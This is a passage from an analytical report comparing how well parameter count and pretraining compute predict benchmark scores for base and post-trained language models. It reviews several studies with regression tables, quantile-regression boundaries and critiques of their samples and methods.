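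Models of the same size can have very different scores even when R² is high. Six of the pairs have a nominal 7 billion parameters. Among these, Falcon has the lowest scores (−3.59 for the base model and −3.69 for the chat model) and Mistral has the highest (0.08 and 0.72). Going by the slopes of the lines, the gap between Falcon and Mistral is equivalent to a sevenfold increase in size among base models and nearly a twelvefold increase among chat models. R² is still high because the whole sample covers such a wide range of sizes.

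### How the choice of models and size measure changes the result

The next table repeats the fit with other choices of models or size measure.

| Fit | Pairs | R², base | R², chat | Residual SD, base | Residual SD, chat | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 26 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.34 |
| Active parameters | 26 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.04 |
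| Without mixture-of-experts models | 23 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.25 |
| 7 billion parameters and more | 21 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.47 |
| Without Qwen1.5 | 18 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.56 |

Base models have the higher R² in every row, but the size of the gap depends on how the analyst counts the parameters of three models. Counting active instead of total parameters reduces the sizes of the two Mixtral models and DBRX by a factor of almost four and leaves the other 23 pairs unchanged. R² then drops to 0.82 for base models and 0.72 for chat models, and a test of the difference gives a t of about 2.2 and a p-value of about 0.04. An analyst who had tried only active parameters could have reported that the link between size and score was significantly weaker after post-training.

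The three models have this much influence because they score far higher than other models with similar active counts. On average they are about two points above the fitted line for base models and almost three points above the line for chat models. They make up 12% of the chat models but contribute 40% of the squared residuals in the chat fit. Leaving them out altogether gives 0.86 and 0.80, with a p-value of 0.25, so the evidence for a real difference comes from three models by two developers. The table also contains five tests, so one p-value of 0.04 isn't very surprising.

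The total parameter count fits both groups better than the active count, but three models are too few to establish that total parameters are the right measure of size for mixture-of-experts models. These three may also be strong for reasons other than their architecture. For example, Databricks trained DBRX on 12 trillion tokens, which was a lot for an open model at the time.

Dropping the five pairs with fewer than 7 billion parameters narrows the range of sizes, which lowers R² from 0.87 to 0.74 for base models and from 0.83 to 0.67 for chat models. The residual standard deviations barely change. The drop of 0.16 for chat models is four times the gap in R² between base and chat models in the main fit.

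The slopes also fall a little, to 3.9 and 3.6 points per tenfold increase in size. The line is slightly too steep for the larger models, which suggests that the true relationship bends. It bends by about the same amount in both groups, so fitting a curve instead probably wouldn't change the comparison much.

Qwen1.5 accounts for eight of the 26 pairs, and within this family size explains 97% of the variance in scores for both base and chat models. Removing Qwen1.5 lowers R² to 0.78 for base models and 0.74 for chat models, partly because the family includes three of the four smallest sizes (the other is Gemma 2B). Whichever family is removed, R² is 0.02 to 0.05 higher for base models, so no single family produces the gap in the main fit. But the 26 pairs come from only nine families, so this consistency is weaker evidence than it would be if the pairs were unrelated.

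### The authors' own results

Ren and colleagues related their scores mainly to pretraining compute. In the version published at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, they report a correlation of 0.96 between the capabilities score and the logarithm of compute for both base and chat models. If this is a Pearson correlation, R² is 0.92 in both groups. A plot in the paper gives a rank correlation of 0.94.

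These values are higher than the R² of 0.87 and 0.83 for size. The comparison is rough, because that version uses 24 base models, 22 chat models and a slightly different set of benchmarks. But the difference is in the expected direction, and the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models show why. The chat version of Llama-2 70B scores 1.21 and that of Llama-3 70B scores 4.58. Size can't explain any of that gap, but compute can explain some of it, because Meta trained the later model on far more text.

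The compute figures also leave out post-training. If they still explain about 92% of the variance among chat models, only about 8% remains for everything else, including differences in post-training. This estimate applies only to the developers' own chat models and to a composite of about twelve benchmarks. In an appendix, Ren and colleagues add that a larger Llama 3.1 model does not beat a smaller one on every test, but that training compute remained highly correlated with capabilities.

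In the later version, the first component explains 78.3% of the variance for base models and 70.8% for chat models. In the proceedings version, the shares are 72% and 71%. That version has fewer models and adds two benchmarks, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and Wikitext (text prediction). Because the gap shrinks from 7.5 points to about one when the models and benchmarks change, it is a poor basis for any general claim about post-training.

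The later version also gives the rank correlation of each benchmark with the capabilities score:

| Benchmark | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 95.5% | 83.8% |
| HellaSwag | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| MMLU | 93.1% | 83.2% |
| GSM8K | 86.6% | 80.7% |
| MATH | 84.4% | 61.5% |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 81.4% | 87.8% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 72.8% | 80.4% |

The correlation with the first component is lower among chat models for nine of the twelve benchmarks, and the average falls from 88% to 83%. MATH has by far the largest drop. The lower correlations and the fall in the first component's share reflect the same pattern, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence. In principal component analysis, a component's share is the average of its squared correlations with the benchmarks. Squaring and averaging the published correlations gives 77% for base models and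 69% for chat models, close to the reported shares.

The pattern still matters for predicting scores on a single test. Size explains the composite about equally well for chat and base models, but the composite predicts MATH scores less well for chat models. Size probably does too, though the published correlations don't prove it, because a benchmark can correlate more strongly with size than with the composite.

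The change is in the opposite direction on tests of conversation and instruction following, which are not part of the composite. MT-Bench, in which another model grades answers in a conversation, has a 64.2% correlation with the capabilities score among base models and a 78.7% correlation among chat models. For IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, the correlation rises from 16.6% to 57.8%. If post-training removes format noise, the correlation should rise on tests where format matters most, as it does here.

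The composite score is less stable for chat models. In the proceedings version, Ren and colleagues removed one benchmark at a time, recalculated the scores, and measured how many standard deviations the most affected models moved. For base models, removing MATH, MMLU or GPQA had a small effect, and removing any other benchmark had less. For chat models, six benchmarks had a small effect and BIG-Bench Hard had a medium one. The choice of benchmarks could therefore affect R² more for chat models than for base models, and may explain some of the gap between 0.87 and 0.83.

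### Limits of the data

All the models date from 2023 and 2024, and post-training has changed a great deal since. Most of these chat models answer directly, without the long written-out reasoning that models now learn through reinforcement learning. If only some developers achieve gains as large as Olmo 3's on MATH, scores could vary much more among models of the same size than they do here. If nearly all developers achieve them, scores could instead cluster near the maximum. The 26 pairs can't show which has happened. They also provide no direct evidence about the closed models most people use, which Ren and colleagues generally left out, partly because they couldn't easily get the probabilities that many of the tests require.

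The base and chat models have separate composite scores, so the difference between the slopes of 4.4 and 4.1 is not evidence that post-training reduced the gain from extra size. For the same reason, Qwen1.5 110B's drop from 4.28 as a base model to 2.46 as a chat model means only that it did worse relative to the other models, which could happen even if its results on every benchmark improved.

Three of the pairs are also not exact matches. For Gemma, the list pairs the original base models with the later version 1.1 of the chat models. For Mistral 7B, it pairs version 0.1 of the base model with a chat model that Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2* describes as a fine-tuned version of base model 0.2. Some of the difference between the two Mistral scores may therefore come from changes to the base model. The mismatches have little effect on the overall fit. Without these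 three pairs, R² is 0.88 for base models and 0.84 for chat models, with a p-value of 0.36.

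## What other studies of size and score have found

Among the 26 pairs, size explained 83% of the variance in scores for chat models and 87% for base models. In other studies size usually explains less, and in one it explains 15%. None of the six studies below fits separate lines to base and chat models. Two test only chat models, three pool base and chat models, and one publishes scores for both without fitting a line to either. The scores from that last study allow the comparison, and they show how much R² can depend on which models a study includes.

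### Human votes on chat models

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two chat models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. A statistical model then turns the votes into a score for each chat model. The simplest version, the Bradley–Terry model, also underlies chess ratings:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(xᵢ − xⱼ)])

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the scores of the two models, and fitting finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable. A model that leads by one point has a 73% chance of winning the vote. Unlike a percentage of correct answers, these scores have no maximum.

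Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, extended this approach to handle ties and correlations between competitors. They tried 30 versions, which ranked the chat models almost identically, so the choice of formula matters little here. They took model sizes, pretraining compute and amounts of training data from Epoch AI's database, keeping only the figures marked as confident. They then regressed the scores on the logarithm of each. The last column below adds 95% intervals from the standard formula for a correlation.

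| Predictor | Chat models | Correlation | R² | 95% interval for R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 31 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.00 to 0.42 |
| Pretraining compute | 27 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.30 to 0.79 |
| Training data | 24 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.17 to 0.74 |

The result for size is barely statistically significant. Even the top of its interval is about half the R² of 0.83 for the chat models in the 26 pairs, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies.

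### Why compute predicts the votes better than size

Pretraining compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so on a logarithmic scale it is a sum:

log C = log 6 + log N + log D

Size would predict scores exactly as well as compute if all models had the same amount of training data, or if data always grew in a fixed relation to size. One of these conditions roughly holds within many model families, but not across developers and years. *From Parameters to Performance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that training data grew from 1 trillion tokens for the first Llama models to 2 trillion for Llama 2 and about 15 trillion for the latest models in the study.

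With those figures, pretraining took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations for Llama 2 70B and about 7.2 × 10²³ for Llama 3 8B. Llama 2 70B is almost nine times as large but used less than 20% more compute. A line fitted to size therefore predicts a much higher score for Llama 2 70B, while a line fitted to compute predicts similar scores for both.

The low R² for size in the Arena data is not due to a narrow range of sizes. The published slopes and correlations imply that log size varied about 1.8 times as much as log training data, yet training data explained more than three times as much of the variance in scores. The same figures suggest that size and training data were almost unrelated among these models, which would make size a poor stand-in for compute. These estimates are rough because each regression uses a slightly different set of models.

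Ameli and colleagues attribute the weak result for size to diminishing returns when developers enlarge a model without also adding data and compute. That is probably part of the explanation, but the models with the most training data also tended to be newer, and newer models usually had better post-training. Some of the variance that data appears to explain may therefore be due to post-training. The regressions include neither release date nor any measure of post-training, so they can't separate the effect of post-training from that of training data.

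They also advise caution because few developers of proprietary models disclose these figures. Many of the strongest chat models are therefore missing, and including them could change all three results.

### Intent classification

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 open models with up to 9 billion parameters on eight sets of requests like those people give voice assistants. The models had to assign each request to a category, such as "set alarm" for "Set an alarm for 7am", a task called intent classification. The prompt listed the allowed categories, and the model had to write the correct one within 20 tokens. Base and chat models received the same prompts.

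Ganesh and colleagues found that a small chat model can beat larger base models. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct averaged 63.2%, while the base models Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B averaged 60.0% and 56.5%. They conclude that instruction tuning is a stronger signal of performance than size among models this small.

They did not fit a regression, but they published the size and average score of 40 models. Fitting a line to log size gives these results:

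| Models included | Number | R² |
|---|---|---|
| All base models | 15 | 0.15 |
| Base models without BLOOM, GPT-J and Pythia | 10 | 0.80 |
| All instruct models | 22 | 0.74 |
| Instruct models without SmolLM2-1.7B | 21 | 0.85 |
| Base models in matched pairs | 7 | 0.93 |
| Instruct models in matched pairs | 7 | 0.89 |

Size explains 15% of the variance in scores across the full pool of base models and 74% across the full pool of chat models. The low value for base models comes almost entirely from five old models trained on far less data: BLOOM-7B, GPT-J-6B and three Pythia models. Pythia-6.9B, for example, scored 13.0%, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.0%. The chat pool has no comparable models. When the five are excluded, size explains 80% of the variance for base models, so the difference between the full pools is not good evidence that post-training removed much format noise.

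A single model has a large effect on the chat pool too. SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct averaged 0.8% on three of the tests, one of which has only seven labels. Guessing labels at random would have scored much higher, so the model was probably failing to write valid labels, which post-training evidently had not taught it to do.

The seven matched pairs avoid the problem of mismatched pools. Their R² is 0.93 for base models and 0.89 for chat models, a gap of the same size and direction as in the 26 pairs. Seven pairs from three families are too few to establish a difference, but they don't suggest that size explains chat scores better.

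Across the pairs, each doubling of size goes with a gain of about 11 points for both the base and the instruct models. Instruction tuning adds an average of 5.4 points, about as much as half a doubling. The comparison between 3 and 7 billion parameters is unusually favorable to tuning because the Qwen2.5 scores level off there. The base score rises only from 53.8% to 60.0%, and the instruct score falls slightly, from 63.2% to 62.5%.

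### Studies that pool base and chat models

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open models on short stories in which one character moves an object that another character has put away. The other character sees the move in some versions but not in others. The story ends with an unfinished sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the", and the model passes if it gives the right location a higher probability than the wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models averaged 56.4%, the best reached 74.5%, and people scored 82.7%.

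A regression on log size, log training tokens and whether the model was instruction-tuned gave an R² of 0.44, so size alone can explain at most 44% of the variation in scores. Only size was a significant predictor, with a tenfold increase adding about 8 points. The regression fits the same size effect for base and chat models, so it can't show whether size explains the scores of one group better.

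The test limits how high R² could be. Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move, so many of the others were probably close to guessing. With 192 passages, a guessing model's score has a standard error of about 3.6 points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the passages are variations on 12 stories.

Instruction tuning may have made little difference here because the test only requires a model to continue a sentence. When Trott and colleagues instead asked the instruction-tuned models a question in their usual chat format, the average score rose from 59.4% to 62%, but the best models did not improve and the main result did not change.

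Post-training mattered far more in a test with open-ended questions. In *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models 236 questions about language, literature and logic, such as what makes a sentence ambiguous or how a speech in *Othello* reveals a character's feelings. Experts compared each response with an ideal answer. The models were two base models, 12 open chat models and three proprietary ones whose sizes Foster and colleagues had to estimate.

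Across all 17 models, the correlation between size and score was 0.56 (R² = 0.31). It was no longer significant without the three proprietary models. Those three had the highest scores, so the result for all 17 depends heavily on the sizes assigned to them. If an estimate of a model's size is based partly on how capable the model seems, the estimate helps create the correlation it is used to test.

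The result for the other 14 is weak evidence that size doesn't matter, because with so few models a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be significant. The two base models also distort the result. DeepSeek-V3 Base, one of the largest models in the study at 671 billion parameters, scored only 2.7%, while the chat model DeepSeek-V3, which is the same size, scored 40.5%. A line that predicts score from size can't fit both, so pooling base and chat models lowers R² even if size predicts scores well within each group.

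The gap between DeepSeek's two versions probably overstates what post-training added, because the base models had a shorter output limit and a base model may not respond to a question with an answer. Still, size seems to have mattered less than post-training in this test. Ministral 3 14B Instruct scored 34.9%, only 5.6 points below DeepSeek-V3, which is 48 times as large. Gemma 4 31B had the highest score of any open model in the study, 51.1%.

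### Factual recall

Factual recall is likely to follow size more closely than other abilities do, because a model can use the same method of reasoning on many problems but has to store each unrelated fact separately. For example, a model can't work out the exact conditions for a tax exemption from general principles. More parameters give it more room for such facts.

*JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) tested 12 chat models on 321 questions from six Japanese certification exams in accounting, tax, financial planning and banking. The exams took place in 2026, after every training cutoff that the developers had reported. The models first answered without tools, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training.

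Among the nine models with public parameter counts, the correlation between total parameters and score was 0.82 (R² = 0.67). With so few models, the 95% interval for R² runs from about 0.12 to 0.92. The two largest, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, share the same pretraining, so they are not really separate evidence about size.

Those two models show how much post-training can add to a score. Both have 2.8 trillion parameters, but K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI made by training K3 further, scored 83.4%, 3.5 points more than K3's 79.9%. The differences between developers are larger. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 73.1%, at least 11 points more than Kimi K2.6, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Mistral Large 4, which each have about twice as many parameters.

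Sugiura and colleagues also examined why the models failed. For most models, the most common cause was a missing or incorrect fact, and errors in arithmetic alone were rare. All the models improved when they could use a terminal and search the web, and the scores of the nine open models moved closer together. Those scores ranged from 50.9% to 83.4% without tools and from 74.7% to 92.9% with them.

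Large models also had less of an advantage when models could use tools. Kimi K2.6 and Mistral Large 4, with about a trillion parameters each, had the two lowest scores of the nine. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 91.5%, slightly more than Kimi K3, which is more than five times as large. These results fit the idea that size had helped mainly by letting models store more facts. But models also differ in how well they use tools, so knowledge doesn't explain all of the change.

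The contrast with coding is consistent with this explanation. Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer terminal, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2%. On the Japanese exams without tools, GPT-6 Astra was about 10 points ahead. These results show that a model can catch up on a skill its developer prioritizes and still lag in specialized knowledge. They don't show that size is responsible, because GPT-6 Astra's size isn't public.

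### Leaderboard models and release date

Wang and colleagues assembled the largest sample, with benchmark scores for about 6,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The sample mixes base models with models given various kinds of further training. They predicted the scores from several features at once, including size, the number of layers and the width of the network. The table gives the R² for three of their ten prediction methods.

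| Benchmark | Linear regression | Nearest neighbors | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| HellaSwag | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which splits the models into groups by their features. It had the highest R² on all six benchmarks. Size and release date reduced its prediction errors the most.

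These values, even those for linear regression, are not directly comparable with the R² for size alone in other studies. The random forest also has an advantage that has little to do with the effect of size. Fine-tunes of the same base model usually have the same number of layers and the same width, so the forest can learn which base model they came from and predict a score typical of that group. The nearest-neighbors method, which averages the scores of the five most similar models, does almost as well, which suggests that much of the improvement over linear regression comes from recognizing related models. The linear results are probably a better guide for forecasting the score of a new family.

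Release date matters because smaller models keep catching up with older, larger ones. In July 2023, it took a model the size of Llama 2 70B to match GPT-3.5 on MMLU. By May 2024, Yi-1.5-9B could do so at about an eighth of that size. A sample that covers several years will therefore contain many models of different sizes with similar scores.

The results for all six benchmarks come from the same collection of models, so differences between them reflect the tests themselves. MMLU, which requires broad knowledge, has the highest R² with all three methods, and TruthfulQA has the lowest. Wang and colleagues also found that post-training raised scores most on TruthfulQA. In a further analysis with separate sets of models, the random forest had an R² of 0.66 for coding and only 0.48 for IFEval, which tests instruction following. A model's size and structure therefore seem to explain less of its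 score on tests where post-training makes a large difference.

### Which differences come from the samples

The table groups the results by type of test. R² is for size alone unless the entry says otherwise.

| Type of test | Study | Models | Number | Sizes (billions of parameters) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General benchmarks, composite | Ren and colleagues' scores | Base | 26 | 0.5 to 180 | 0.87 |
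| General benchmarks, composite | Ren and colleagues' scores | Chat | 26 | 0.5 to 180 | 0.83 |
| General benchmarks, separate | Wang and colleagues | Mixed | about 6,000 | Mostly 8 or less | 0.32 to 0.54 (several predictors, linear) |
| Intent classification | Ganesh and colleagues | Base | 15 | 0.5 to 8 | 0.15 |
| Intent classification | Ganesh and colleagues | Chat | 22 | 0.1 to 9 | 0.74 |
| Intent classification, matched pairs | Ganesh and colleagues | Base | 7 | 0.5 to 8 | 0.93 |
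| Intent classification, matched pairs | Ganesh and colleagues | Chat | 7 | 0.5 to 8 | 0.89 |
| False beliefs | Trott and colleagues | Mixed | 41 | Up to 32 | 0.44 (three predictors) |
| Specialized knowledge | Sugiura and colleagues | Chat | 9 | Up to 2,800 | 0.67 |
| Language and literature | Foster and colleagues | Mixed | 17 | 3 to 671, plus three estimates | 0.31 |
| Human votes | Ameli and colleagues | Chat | 31 | Wide range | 0.15 |

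The difference between 0.15 and 0.93 for base models in intent classification is entirely due to the sample, because the test, the prompts, the scoring and the range of sizes were the same. The samples differed mainly in their mix of old and new models, which can evidently matter as much as the range of sizes.

The mix of models may also explain much of the gap between human votes and the composite benchmarks. In the Arena data, model size was only weakly related to the amount of training data, and compute predicted the votes far better than size did. But voters may also reward qualities that benchmarks don't measure, such as a clear style. Separating the two explanations would require comparing votes and benchmark scores for the same chat models.

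The small number of models affects the Japanese exam result most. Its R² is 0.67, with an interval that easily includes 0.31, the R² for language and literature. The literature study also pools base and chat models, which lowers its R². These two results therefore can't show that knowledge scores follow size more closely than literary analysis scores do. The leaderboard gives better evidence of a difference between types of test, because models from the same collection took both MMLU and TruthfulQA.

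## Typical scores and the best scores attainable after post-training

R² measures how closely scores follow the average for models of a given size. But a developer with a fixed compute budget may care more about the score a well-made chat model could reach than about the average. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated this attainable score from thousands of open models. They argue that pretraining compute predicts it reliably on most benchmarks, even though chat models built with the same compute often score very differently.

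### How to estimate an attainable score

Zhang and colleagues used about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and tested about 2,400 more, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The main analysis covers six benchmarks. IFEval, BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA appeared above. The others are MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in MATH), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and MuSR (multistep reasoning about long stories). Zhang and colleagues assigned each post-trained model the pretraining compute of its base model.

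They define the attainable score as the 98th percentile, the score that only 2% of post-trained models with a given amount of compute exceed. They used quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile instead of the mean, to find how this score changes with compute. The method minimizes the sum of absolute errors, weighting errors above the line differently from those below it. *Quantile Regression* (Koenker and Hallock, 2001) credits the method to a 1978 paper by Koenker and Bassett.

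The weighted error is called the pinball loss. If r is a model's score minus the value of the boundary at its compute, the loss for the 98th percentile is:

loss = 0.98 × r if the model is above the boundary

loss = 0.02 × |r| if the model is below it

A model 10 points above the boundary therefore adds 9.8 to the total loss, while one 10 points below adds only 0.2. This weighting puts the boundary at the 98th percentile. Suppose 100 models have the same compute and five of them are above the boundary. Raising the boundary by one point reduces the loss by 0.98 for each of those five, or 4.9 in all, and increases it by 0.02 for each of the other 95, or 1.9 in all, so the boundary should go up. Once only two models are above it, the decrease and the increase are both 1.96, and raising the boundary further no longer reduces the total loss.

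The boundary is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + exp[−(a + βz)])

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, y₀ is the floor and y₀ + L is the ceiling. Zhang and colleagues fitted the floor, the ceiling, a and β. They required β to be zero or more, so the curve can level off but can't fall.

Zhang and colleagues had good reasons not to use the highest score at each level of compute. The maximum tends to rise as people submit more models, and one odd result can determine it. For example, a model called Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard and 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next-best models built on the same base reached only 36% and 8%. They didn't establish the cause, but they note that several teams usually reproduce a real improvement, whereas an isolated jump may come from overfitting to the benchmark or from leaked questions.

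The 98th percentile is still hard to estimate where there are few models. Zhang and colleagues list the base models that appear at least ten times in each period. Up to June 2024, these account for 436 post-trained models, of which 299 come from two bases, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. Llama-3 70B has 26, so its top model alone is almost 4% of its group. The boundary at high compute therefore depends heavily on a few models and on the assumed shape of the curve.

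### How well the boundary predicts later models

To test the boundary, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods. The first ended in June 2024, and each of the others lasted three months. They fitted the boundary to one period and applied it to the next. They also compared the sigmoid with three alternatives: a constant that ignores compute, a separate constant for each range of compute, and a more flexible rising curve called an I-spline. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks and three tests. Pinball loss is in thousandths, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

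| Boundary | Pinball loss, same period | Pinball loss, next period | Calibration error, same period | Calibration error, next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5.35 | 6.23 | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| Constant for each range | 4.01 | 5.00 | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| I-spline | 4.00 | 4.92 | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| Sigmoid | 4.08 | 4.93 | 1.8% | 2.2% |

Calibration error is the gap between the share of models at or below the boundary and the intended 98%, measured within ranges of compute. On later models it was 2.2% for the sigmoid and 3.6% for the constant. The sigmoid did better, but a low calibration error alone does not show that a boundary is useful. A boundary that predicted a perfect score at every level of compute would have 100% of the models at or below it, and so an error of only 2%.

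The pinball loss is better evidence because it penalizes a boundary that is far too high. The sigmoid reduced it by 24% within the same period and by 21% in the next. This proportional reduction in loss is known as R¹, and *Spatially varying quantile downscaling of summer temperature from atmospheric circulation* (2026), which uses it for weather data, describes it as the direct counterpart of R². The two are on different scales, however. If scores were normally distributed with the same scatter at every level of compute, they would be related by:

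R¹ = 1 − √(1 − R²)

An R¹ of 0.24 would then correspond to an R² of about 0.42, but this is only a rough guide because benchmark scores don't meet those conditions. *Modelling and Forecasting the Realized Range Conditional Quantiles* (2014), a finance paper, adds that R¹ measures the fit at one percentile, not the overall fit. Comparing 0.24 with the R² of 0.83 for the 26 chat models therefore doesn't show that the upper edge is less predictable than the average.

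The boundary was stable on BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, four of the six benchmarks. On these four, the share of later models at or below it stayed within two percentage points of 98%. Too many later models exceeded it on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval, especially in the earliest test.

A forecast one quarter ahead is an easy test, since many of the later models are new fine-tunes of the same bases. The 2,400 additional models are a harder test, because some came out a year after the leaderboard closed and use new base models. The old boundaries still lay above the best scores on most benchmarks. The main exceptions were again on MATH Level 5, where the boundary had risen mostly at high compute.

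### Wide scatter below a steady edge

A small invented example shows how the best score at a given level of compute can be predictable when individual scores aren't. It has one base model at each of four levels of compute, and five chat models made from each base model.

| Pretraining compute | Base score | Chat scores | Chat average | Best chat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 26 | 20, 24, 30, 36, 40 | 30 | 40 |
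| 10²³ | 37 | 18, 28, 36, 48, 50 | 36 | 50 |
| 10²⁴ | 35 | 20, 30, 42, 58, 60 | 42 | 60 |
| 10²⁵ | 48 | 22, 32, 50, 66, 70 | 48 | 70 |

The best chat score rises by exactly 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute. But a line fitted to all 20 chat scores has an R² of only 0.19, and a typical model lies about 15 points from it. Bad post-training can produce a low score at any level of compute, so the lowest scores barely change, while the highest scores rise as base models become more capable.

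Ecologists often meet this pattern. The amount of suitable habitat may limit how many animals a site can support, but disease or hunting can keep the number far below that limit. *A gentle introduction to quantile regression for ecologists* (Cade and Noon, 2003) explains that a predictor may have little or no relationship with the mean but a useful one with another part of the distribution. In two applications, *Estimating effects of limiting factors with regression quantiles* (Cade, Terrell and Schroeder, 1999) found that limiting factors had larger effects on upper percentiles than on the mean. Likewise, a tenfold increase in compute in the example adds 10 points to the best score but only 6 to the average.

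The base scores in the table fall from 37 to 35 as compute rises from 10²³ to 10²⁴. Zhang and colleagues found many such reversals among real base models from different families, while the best post-trained scores rose much more consistently with compute. They conclude that attainable post-trained performance is "much more predictable" than base-model performance.

R² can still be lower for chat models. In the example it is 0.19 for the chat models and 0.84 for the base models, even though only the base models have a reversal in the columns being compared. The comparison is between individual base scores and a summary of many chat scores, which smooths out much of the noise. Individual chat models also show reversals, since the weakest one at 10²⁵ scores 22, far below the best one at 10²².

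The two calibration errors that Zhang and colleagues cite for the claim, 2.2% and 3.6%, don't settle it either. Both are for post-trained models, so they show that compute helps to predict the upper edge, but not that post-trained models are more predictable than base models. The steady rise of the fitted sigmoid isn't evidence, because the fitting method doesn't allow the curve to fall. A fair test would compare the same statistic, such as the average score or the 98th percentile, in both groups, with equal numbers of models at each level of compute. That is difficult because a developer usually releases one base model of each size, while other people may make hundreds of chat models from it.

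They fitted boundaries against parameter count separately for base and post-trained models, which allows a direct comparison of the two. On MuSR, larger base models had no clear advantage over smaller ones, but larger post-trained models did. On some reasoning tests, size may therefore matter more after post-training, at least for the best scores. On the other benchmarks, the results for size were largely similar to those for compute.

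### Knowledge and mathematics

The attainable score also depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model pretrained with 10²⁴ operations, somewhat more than Llama 3 8B used, can reach 83% on IFEval, 70% on BIG-Bench Hard, 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on MATH Level 5, 54% on MuSR and 42% on GPQA.

Base models already come close to the post-trained boundary on MMLU-Pro, which tests a lot of knowledge. They are far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, where post-training raises scores the most. Differences between post-training recipes can therefore affect these scores more, which may be why the correlation between MATH and the capabilities score was much lower for chat models than for base models in Ren and colleagues' data.

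To see how the effect of size has changed, Zhang and colleagues fitted another model of the 98th percentile, q, with both size and release date:

log[q / (1 − q)] = α + βx + φ(t) + δg + θxg

Here x is the logarithm of the parameter count and φ(t) is a smooth trend over time. The indicator g is 0 in the early part of the data and 1 in the late part, so the effect of size is β early and β + θ late. The left side is the log-odds of the attainable score. Log-odds have no maximum, so the effect of size doesn't have to shrink as scores approach 100%.

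| Benchmark | Size effect, early | Size effect, late | Attainable score at 13 billion parameters, early | Attainable score at 13 billion parameters, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.00 | 0.47 | 15% | 52% |

The best 13-billion-parameter models went from solving almost none of the hard mathematics problems to solving nearly all of them. They also improved greatly on MMLU-Pro but still got almost half the questions wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that scale still limits knowledge and that post-training doesn't remove the advantage of larger base models.

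More surprisingly, the size effects grew on both benchmarks, and the late effect is larger for mathematics than for knowledge. Mathematics looks less dependent on size because small models have little room left to improve. Assuming that x is a natural logarithm, the late figures imply that a model with 130 billion parameters could reach about 99% on MATH Level 5 and 76% on MMLU-Pro, which is 5 points higher in mathematics and 24 points higher in knowledge than a model a tenth of the size. A harder mathematics test might show a large advantage for bigger models again.

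The mathematics results also show how quickly an attainable score can go out of date. The estimate of 54% for 10²⁴ operations pools all the leaderboard periods, while the 94% for a model with 13 billion parameters applies to the end of a dataset that includes newer models. Some of the difference may come from longer pretraining, since models with the same parameter count can be trained with different amounts of compute, but much of it probably comes from better training methods. The early boundary was far too low to rule out strong mathematics scores in small models.

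### Hooker's argument that size matters less

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argues that size and compute have become poor guides to ability. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she criticizes laws that single out models above a fixed amount of training compute. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), she attributes much recent progress to methods that add little training compute, such as instruction tuning, preference training and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs.

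Her evidence includes small models that beat much larger ones. She writes that Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and that Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. She also plots the models with more than 13 billion parameters that scored below the best smaller model on the first Open LLM Leaderboard, and finds that their number grew over time.

The individual examples of smaller models beating larger ones are weaker evidence than they seem. On Ren and colleagues' composite, Falcon 180B outscores Llama-3 8B in both the base and chat versions. Falcon 180B was weak for its size, but whether Llama-3 8B beats it depends on the tests. Comparing BLOOM, a base model, with Aya 23, a chat model, mixes the effect of size with that of post-training.

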